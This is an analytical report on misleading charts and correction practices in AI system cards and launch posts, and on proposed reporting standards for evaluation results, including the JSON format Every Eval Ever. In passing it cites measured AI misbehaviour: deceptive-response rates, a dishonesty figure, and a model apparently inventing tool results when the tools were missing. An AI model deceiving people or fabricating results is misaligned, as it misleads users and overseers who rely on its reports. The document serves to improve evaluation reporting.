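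An earlier slide of scores on the coding test SWE-bench had the opposite fault, with correct numbers and wrong bars. FlowingData, a website about data visualization, pointed out that the bar for 69.1% was the same height as the bar for 30.8%, and that the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. GPT-5's best score, 74.9%, was only about 1.08 times o3's 69.1%, but if its bar was in proportion to the one for 30.8%, it was about 2.4 times as tall as o3's. This is message exaggeration, and the bar for 52.8% also made that score look higher than o3's.

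OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on Reddit that the numbers on one slide were accurate but the bars were not, and that "on another slide we screwed up numbers". This explanation matches both charts. Altman blamed human error by tired people working late. OpenAI corrected the charts in its launch post, but the original video was still on its YouTube channel when PC Gamer published its article.

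The corrected SWE-bench chart came with a note that OpenAI had used 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Some observers asked whether OpenAI had dropped the other 23 to stay ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had scored 74.5%. GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks would be about 71.5% if it had failed those 23 and about 76.1% if it had solved them. Readers therefore can't tell from the published scores which model was better on the full set, and they could not have discovered this problem from the bars alone, even if OpenAI had drawn them correctly.

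### How developers publish corrections

Anthropic lists changes to its system cards in a changelog on the second page, but some entries are more detailed than others. The only entry in the June 2026 changelog for Claude Opus 4.8 includes the old wording ("a 1M token limit"), the new wording ("an unlimited token budget") and the section. When Anthropic corrected a figure description in the Claude Fable 5 card, it mentioned only "a minor error". A reader who relied on that description would have to find the old version to learn whether the error mattered.

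OpenAI dates at least some changes where they occur. In its GPT-5 system card, the section on monitoring the model's reasoning opens with a note that OpenAI added it on 24 April 2026. A reader who goes straight to that section will see the date, but could easily miss a changelog at the front.

A chart may need replacing even when its labels, numbers and marks all agree. In June 2026, Anthropic's launch post *Claude Sonnet 5* charted scores against cost on BrowseComp, a web research test. Anthropic replaced the chart the same day. Its changelog said the original data came from a simpler method than its standard one and underestimated the new model. The replacement followed the method in the system card, which allowed the model 10 million tokens per task. Comparing the first chart's test settings with those in the system card would have revealed the difference, but checking the chart against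 its own data would not have.

A developer's blog post, *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, criticised the replacement. The old chart's cost axis ended at around $10 and the new one's at $50. Anthropic had removed the old chart, so readers could compare the two only through screenshots. The post calls for both charts, both data tables, the exact difference in method and a time-stamped note. Its claim that Anthropic "tampered" with the evidence goes too far, since the changelog gives the date, the reason and the direction of the error. But asking for the old chart and the data is reasonable, especially when a correction makes the company's product look better.

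At least one publication passed on the correction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026) has an update at the top, dated the day after the launch, with a new chart from Anthropic. According to the update, Sonnet 5 was roughly level with Opus 4.8 on the test and further ahead of its predecessor than the first chart showed. Anyone who had already read the article would have had to return to it to see the update.

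Nobody appears to have measured how many people who see a faulty AI chart later see the correction. A changelog helps people who reopen the document, but not those who saw only a screenshot or the video. Developers could reach more of them by sending corrections to the outlets that covered the launch, as Anthropic did, and by adding a note to the original video. Printing a version date inside each image would also let someone with a copy check it against the changelog.

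### AI models as checkers

The reader who noticed the Mythos Preview error uploaded the card, which has about 245 pages, to Anthropic's chat website and asked Opus 4.6 to find issues in its plots. The request didn't mention honesty or labels, but Opus 4.6 listed the "dishonesty" figure first and also flagged the hallucination figure. A check like this takes a few minutes and would have caught both errors before publication.

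This is only one case, and the reader did not report how many of the other warnings were false alarms. Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025), in *Is this chart lying to me?*, give a better idea of how often to expect them. They collected 2,604 real charts, about 69% of which had at least one of 12 design faults, and gave AI models the definitions of the faults and asked which ones each chart had. The two best models, both from OpenAI, had these results:

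| Measure | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Charts correctly judged misleading or sound | 84.1% | 83.5% |
| Misleading charts detected | 94.3% | 90.1% |
| Warnings that were correct | 84.5% | 86.6% |
| Misleading charts with exactly the right faults named | 53.6% | 58.8% |

A program that called every chart misleading would score about 69% on the first row, so the scores there are less impressive than they look. We can calculate the false alarm rate from the other rows. In 1,000 charts with the same mix, 690 would be misleading and 310 sound. GPT-4.1 would detect 651 of the misleading ones. Since 84.5% of its warnings were correct, it would give 651 ÷ 0.845, or about 770, warnings in total. The other 119 would be for sound charts, a false alarm rate of 38% (119 ÷ 310). The same calculation gives 31% for o3.

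Most figures in a system card are presumably sound, so false alarms at that rate would far outnumber the real errors. If 2 of 100 figures were faulty, GPT-4.1 would probably flag both, along with about 37 sound ones. Newer models may do better, and plain bar charts may cause fewer false alarms than the varied designs in the test. Still, the numbers support the Mythos Preview reader's advice to ask the model to rank its suspicions and check at least the top three.

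Models also have trouble with bars that don't match their numbers, as in OpenAI's SWE-bench slide. This was the most common fault in the collection, appearing in 32% of the charts. Of the 30 GPT-4.1 mistakes on real charts that the researchers examined, 10 came from misjudging the size of a bar, slice or other shape, and 14 came from misapplying a definition, such as calling a chart with two lines a dual-axis chart.

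A simple program is more trustworthy for some faults. Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues wrote a linter, which applies fixed rules to a chart's axis data to detect problems such as truncation or inversion. On computer-generated charts with known axis data, 99.7% of its warnings were correct, but it found only about half of the misleading charts because it covered only six of the faults. On real charts, where another program extracted the axis data from images, it found only 20.4% of the misleading ones. A developer has the original data, so it can run a linter without extracting axis data from images.

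The study left out deceptive titles and annotations, so it didn't cover errors like those in the Mythos Preview captions. Opus 4.6 could find the caption errors by comparing each caption with the text around it, without measuring any bars. Language models are probably better suited to this kind of comparison, but one success doesn't show how reliable they are at it.

### AI models as readers

People also ask AI models to summarise reports or answer questions about charts without suspecting an error in them. A model that can find an error when asked to look for one may still repeat it in a summary.

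Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, asked 18 models questions about 143 misleading charts. The models answered 25.6% correctly on average, no better than guessing. They scored 27.4% on charts with inverted axes and 23.5% on those with truncated axes. Two of the sets of charts had also been used to test people:

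| Test set | People, sound charts | People, misleading charts | Models, sound charts | Models, misleading charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALVI | 80% | 39% | 51% | 24% |
| CHARTOM | 89% | 49% | 47% | 21% |

People's scores fell further than the models', but only because the models did so badly on well-designed charts. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models read charts.

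*Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models* tested some newer models and separated the effect of a misleading design from a model's ordinary mistakes. The researchers made 800 pairs of charts, each pair showing the same data in a sound and a misleading design. Ten models answered neutral questions about both charts, such as what the overall trend was, on a seven-point scale. The "deception score" is how much further a model's answer is from the true one on the misleading chart than on the sound chart, averaged across pairs. If the true answer is 6 and a model picks 6 on the sound chart and 2 on the misleading one, that pair contributes 4.

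Inverted axes misled the models most, just as they misled nearly all the students in the experiment by Rho and colleagues. Eight of the ten models had deception scores between about 2.0 and 2.6 on those charts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.18, though it mistook a moderate increase for a moderate decrease in one example. Truncated axes added no more than 0.66 points to any model's score.

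Models do better when they write down the data before answering. In the same study, one copy of a model described the chart's values and axes, and a second copy answered using both the description and the image. This reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall deception score from 0.099 to 0.024, and most of the other models improved too. Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues replaced the image with a table of values that a model had extracted from it. This raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15.4 to 19.6 percentage points for the three models they tested, but lowered it on sound charts by up to 8.5 points, mainly because of errors in the extracted tables. Publishing the data beside the figure would avoid those errors.

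None of these methods would help with a wrong label. A model that extracted the data from the "dishonesty" figure would copy 80.0% correctly and still describe it as a dishonesty rate.

### Four checks before publication

The published errors suggest four checks, in this order. The data come first because the later checks are of little use if the numbers are wrong.

1. Recompute one value from the raw results, preferably the one most likely to reach a headline. Dividing the number of deceptive responses by the total would have given 16.5% for GPT-5 instead of 50.0%. Then read a few of the responses that the value counts. Mythos Preview's 84.8% on missing tools represents 424 of 500 responses, and opening even five of those 424 would have shown whether they contained invented results.
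2. Compare the marks with the numbers. On a bar chart that starts at zero, each bar's height divided by its value should give the same result. It is safer still to have the plotting program draw the bars and print the numbers from the same file, so that nobody retypes a value or resizes a bar by hand.
3. Read the title against the axis label, the caption and the surrounding text. Work out which model is best according to the caption, then check that the text names the same one. An AI model is useful here as a second reader if someone checks its warnings. Compare the test settings with those in any other document that reports the result, which would have exposed the problem with the Sonnet 5 chart.
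4. Show the figure to people who have not seen it, without the text around it, and ask which model is safer and by how much. Asking whether the chart is clear is not enough, since most of the Austrian patients described earlier found their charts easy to understand, including some who misread them.

One test reader is rarely enough for the last check. If a quarter of readers would misread a figure, a single test reader has a 75% chance of reading it correctly, which would leave the problem unnoticed. The chance that every test reader reads it correctly falls to about 24% with five people and about 6% with ten.

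AI models are a poor substitute for human readers when testing a chart because they make different mistakes. On charts that represent values by area, people answered 91.5% of questions correctly, while the models tested by Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues answered 5.6% correctly. On charts with two vertical axes, the models answered 35.4% correctly and people 16.1%. A dual-axis chart that AI models read correctly could therefore still confuse most people.

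## Recording direction and scale in reporting standards

A figure is easier to check when testers store each result's direction and scale alongside the number. A plotting program could then print the direction automatically, and someone with only a screenshot could look it up. Since August 2025, researchers have proposed four reporting standards for AI tests: two templates for written reports and two formats for databases of results. Only the database format Every Eval Ever requires testers to state a metric's direction, and none of the four gives much guidance on figures beyond calling for clear labels.

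### Templates for written reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. An assessor gives a point, half a point or nothing for each criterion, counting only information in the developer's report.

One criterion reveals a metric's direction, though none requires developers to state it. For full credit on this criterion, the developer must state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether it chose those thresholds before running the test. In the worked example, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, and a score of 60% or more means that further testing is needed. Readers learn that higher scores are more worrying and at what score the concern begins, whereas the words "lower is safer" would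 give only the direction. A harm rate, such as the share of passwords leaked, rarely has such a threshold, so readers would still need a stated direction.

For full credit on results, STREAM accepts numbers in text, in a table or in "a graph with clear text labelling". Its criteria also include a measure of uncertainty and the number of test runs. A bar chart with a truncated axis and no stated direction could meet all of these criteria.

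*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary card for each model. For each test, the developer lists the benchmark, metric, score and prompting method. The card has no field for direction or scale, and the three examples that the researchers filled in from public documents show why both matter.

The card for OLMo 2, an openly released language model, lists a safety score of 80.6 and marks the metric "N.A", for not available. The developers had published only this average over six datasets. Higher presumably means safer, since few developers would promote a model that failed about 80% of the time, but readers have to guess. The card for a small Qwen model gives a coding-contest result as "842 / 33.7%", in a column where the other scores are all below 100. These numbers are a rating and a percentile, which use different scales.

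McCaslin and colleagues describe tests of dangerous capabilities as a key component of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Dhar and colleagues note that Article 55 of the AI Act requires model evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but a duty to test a model doesn't determine how to label a chart of the results.

### The Every Eval Ever format

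The EvalEval Coalition, which criticised AI companies' charts in August 2025, has since worked on the data behind them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format for test results and a public database that held more than 200,000 of them by May 2026. Each record is a JSON file, which is structured text that both people and programs can read. It identifies the model, the source of the result and, where known, the test settings.

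Every result must include a true-or-false field called "lower_is_better". Other fields can give the type of score, its minimum and maximum, and the names of any levels. Batzner and colleagues use a score of 0.31 to show why the direction is needed. This score is favourable on a toxicity metric, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test that measures the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

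Here is how a tester might record the result for the invented model A, which leaked a password in 2 of 100 tests. This is the part of the file that describes one result:

```json
{
  "evaluation_name": "password_leak",
  "source_data": {
    "dataset_name": "Invented password test",
    "source_type": "other"
  },
  "metric_config": {
    "evaluation_description": "Passwords leaked, share of all tests",
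    "lower_is_better": true,
    "score_type": "continuous",
    "min_score": 0,
    "max_score": 1
  },
  "score_details": {
    "score": 0.02,
    "uncertainty": {
      "confidence_interval": {
        "lower": 0.0055,
        "upper": 0.070,
        "confidence_level": 0.95,
        "method": "Wilson"
      },
      "num_samples": 100
    }
  }
}
```

Recording the maximum possible score prevents a hundredfold error. If the maximum is 1, a score of 0.02 means 2%, or one leak in 50 tests. If the maximum is 100, the same score means 0.02%, or one leak in 5,000. The minimum and maximum fields describe the range of possible scores, so they don't determine where a chart's axis should start or end.

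For ratings such as low, medium and high, the tester stores the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and lists the names separately. Version 0.2.0 of the format also allows −1 to mean "unknown". This is risky for danger ratings, where lower is better, because a program that ignored this special meaning would rank an unrated model as the safest. Leaving the score blank would reduce that risk.

A record can also have the wrong direction. lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running tests, labels its metrics with the opposite field, "higher_is_better", so the coalition's converter has to swap true and false. If it copied the values unchanged, accuracy would be recorded as a lower-is-better metric. The automatic validator would probably accept the record, because it checks the type of each value, and true and false have the same type.

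People who did not run the tests often have to supply the direction. About 71% of the runs in the database came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. When a paper's table doesn't state a direction, whoever converts it has to infer it, and a mistake would look as authoritative as a value from the original testers.

### Where a yes-or-no field fails

For an attack success rate, "lower_is_better: true" is all that a program needs to rank models. Other safety metrics don't fit.

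| Metric | Problem with true or false | What would work |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on a mixture of prompts | Refusing is good on harmful prompts and bad on harmless ones | Two results, one for each type of prompt |
| BBQ bias score | Zero is best, and scores can fall on either side | A target value |
| Skill at finding software flaws | Useful to defenders and to attackers | "No preferred direction" |

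The format can already handle the refusal rate if the tester records separate results for harmful and harmless prompts. An optional companion file stores each prompt and response, with room for tags. If the tester tags every prompt as harmful or harmless, anyone can later split a combined rate into the two.

The bias score is harder to record because the best score is zero. Claude Opus 4.1 was closer to zero than Opus 4 on both sets of BBQ questions, but its score was higher on one set and lower on the other. A program that relies on the field will therefore rank the models wrongly on one set, whichever value the tester enters. The tester could instead record the distance from zero and mark it as lower-is-better. Programs would then rank the models correctly, but the record would no longer show whether the answers leaned towards stereotypes or against them.

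A required true-or-false field also forces people to record a preferred direction for metrics that have no clear one, such as METR's time horizons. A field with four options (higher, lower, target and none) would cover all these cases, with a second field for the target value.

Under the project's rules, maintainers can add an optional field as a routine decision, but a change that breaks existing records needs a proposal and community review. An optional target value would therefore be the quicker fix, though older programs would ignore it and keep ranking bias scores by the yes-or-no field.

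Readers need to know what a score is a share or average of, as well as its direction. Batzner and colleagues give the example of perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 5.47 when the software averaged the prediction error over tokens and 8.79 when it averaged the same total error over words. As with hallucination rates, the metric's name has to include the denominator.

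### Marking an aggregate

The format doesn't distinguish a result on one test from an average over several. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a July 2026 list of comments on version 0.2.2, one reviewer pointed out that "Mean win rate", a summary across a suite of tests, has the same structure as the individual results below it. The reviewer's software had to guess which was which.

Another reviewer replied that every score is an aggregate unless it describes a single prompt. That is true, but a third reviewer gave an example of why the distinction matters. Global MMLU Lite, a multilingual test, has a score for each language and an average across all languages, and a program can't reliably tell them apart. A chart made from those records could show the average as the score for another language. Similarly, a safety chart could show OLMo 2's 80.6 as the result of a single test.

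The third reviewer preferred nesting results inside one another over adding an "is aggregate" label. Nesting seems better because a label would show that a score is an average but not what was averaged. The summary lists 79 open comments and no resolved ones. The most-discussed fields it lists include the metric's identifier and the score type but not the direction field, "lower_is_better", so direction has attracted little debate.

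*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from the similarly named EvalCards, takes results from Every Eval Ever and adds information about the benchmarks and models. It gives each score a path with up to five nested levels. The table shows the path for GPT-5's score of 0.994 on the mathematics test MATH.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
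| Composite | A named collection of benchmarks, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | Part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

With this structure, a score for one language in Global MMLU Lite can be recorded at the split level, and the average for all languages at the benchmark level above it. An index that combines several benchmarks belongs at the composite level. A plotting program could then prevent users from drawing scores from different levels as neighbouring bars, or at least label the average.

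When the original record doesn't mark an aggregate, the Evaluation Cards software still has to infer the right level from names, so it is more reliable for testers to state the level.

In its summary view for non-specialists, Evaluation Cards reduces the metric's details to one sentence, such as "Higher scores rank higher". This summary doesn't fix the problem with the direction field either, because readers could mistake a high rank on a test of dangerous skills for a good result.

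### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues used their system to audit 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 entries, each for one model and one metric on a particular part of a benchmark. Of these entries, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Most tests required only two such details, the maximum response length and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's output is. Tests of AI agents also required details such as the plan and limits of the run.

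Both the developer and an outside party had published results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic details, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that Evaluation Cards checks for, equivalent to three of 28 fields. This figure probably understates what benchmark designers have published, because the project takes much of its documentation from automatically generated benchmark cards and had matching cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore almost certainly had no card, even if its designers had described it thoroughly in a paper.

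The audit shows which information people supply without much pressure. Every benchmark had a score and a score type, but none had a link to a preregistration, a plan that testers publish before running the test. In the Every Eval Ever database, an average of only 30% of rows across 31 source formats included the number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate. Voluntary fields that need extra work from testers will probably stay mostly empty. The audit cannot show whether developers have rejected the new standards, because most of the results predate them.

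The "lower_is_better" field should be omitted less often because a record without it is invalid. Its value could still be wrong, and an audit of missing fields would not detect that.

EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the project's live website, reports that 78% of results are missing at least one setup detail, compared with 96.5% in the audit. The website covers 134,652 entries, more than twice as many as the audit. The lower figure could reflect the new entries or a different list of details, so it isn't good evidence that developers have become more open.

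### Standards for data and standards for figures

Charts would need their own standard, because a data standard governs only the records that testers store. A developer could publish a perfect Every Eval Ever record and still draw the result on an inverted axis or, as OpenAI did with GPT-5's coding scores, print the right numbers above bars of the wrong height. A well-labelled chart can also come from a record that doesn't state the metric's direction. The two standards need to be linked, and a plotting program could do this by taking the label, interval and values from the record.

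A figure standard could be short:

1. Print inside the image what the metric counts, out of what total, and which direction is better or safer. If neither direction is preferable, say so.
2. Start bars at zero. Mark any truncated, inverted or logarithmic axis on the axis itself.
3. Print each value, the number of tests behind it, and the kind of interval shown.
4. Label every average as an average and name its parts. If panels have different directions, mark each one.
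5. Print the date and the identifier of the data record.

For the password test, the printed text could read: "Passwords leaked, % of 100 tests per model. Lower is safer. Bars start at 0%; lines show 95% Wilson intervals. Record 7f3a, 3 June 2026."

The last item would help people who have only a screenshot. Batzner and colleagues propose never editing a record once the database has accepted it. A correction would be a new record, and the old one would stay, with a pointer to its replacement. Someone with an old copy of a chart could then follow the identifier to the corrected result and compare the two. Readers could not do this when Anthropic removed its first cost chart for Claude Sonnet 5.

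### The case against a mandatory standard

A regulator could require these five items in every published safety figure, but developers could comply without telling readers anything useful. A chart of an unrepresentative test can have a correct direction, a zero baseline and a valid interval, and a compliance badge might make readers trust it more. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by dropping vague questions from STREAM, but they acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluation is badly flawed.

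Rigid rules can also make some figures worse. A requirement to call one direction better would repeat the fault in "lower_is_better", and a ban on truncated axes would hide small differences that matter. Allowing enough exceptions to avoid these problems makes the rules harder to enforce, because assessors have to agree on when an exception applies. For example, checking whether a bar starts at zero is much easier than checking whether a truncated axis was justified.

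The added work is a weaker objection, even though safety teams have tight commercial deadlines and a system card may have dozens of figures. The testers already know the direction and the sample size, and a plotting program can print them on every chart. The greater risk is that developers would respond to legal liability for each figure by publishing fewer of them, which would leave readers with fewer misleading charts but also less information.

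Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards to be permissive. A partly completed card is still useful, and the system shows readers what is missing without grading the card. The EvalEval Coalition treats an undisclosed detail as a claim the developer chose not to make, rather than an error. This makes it easier to include old results and results from small research groups. The approach is less convincing for large developers, whose entries had none of the basic details in the direct comparison with outsiders.

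The direction label is the best candidate for a mandatory rule. It takes only a few words, an assessor can check it against the data record, and developers can still use any chart design they might have good reason to choose. Leaderboard and database operators could require the label before publishing results, without waiting for a law, provided they accept "no preferred direction" as an answer.
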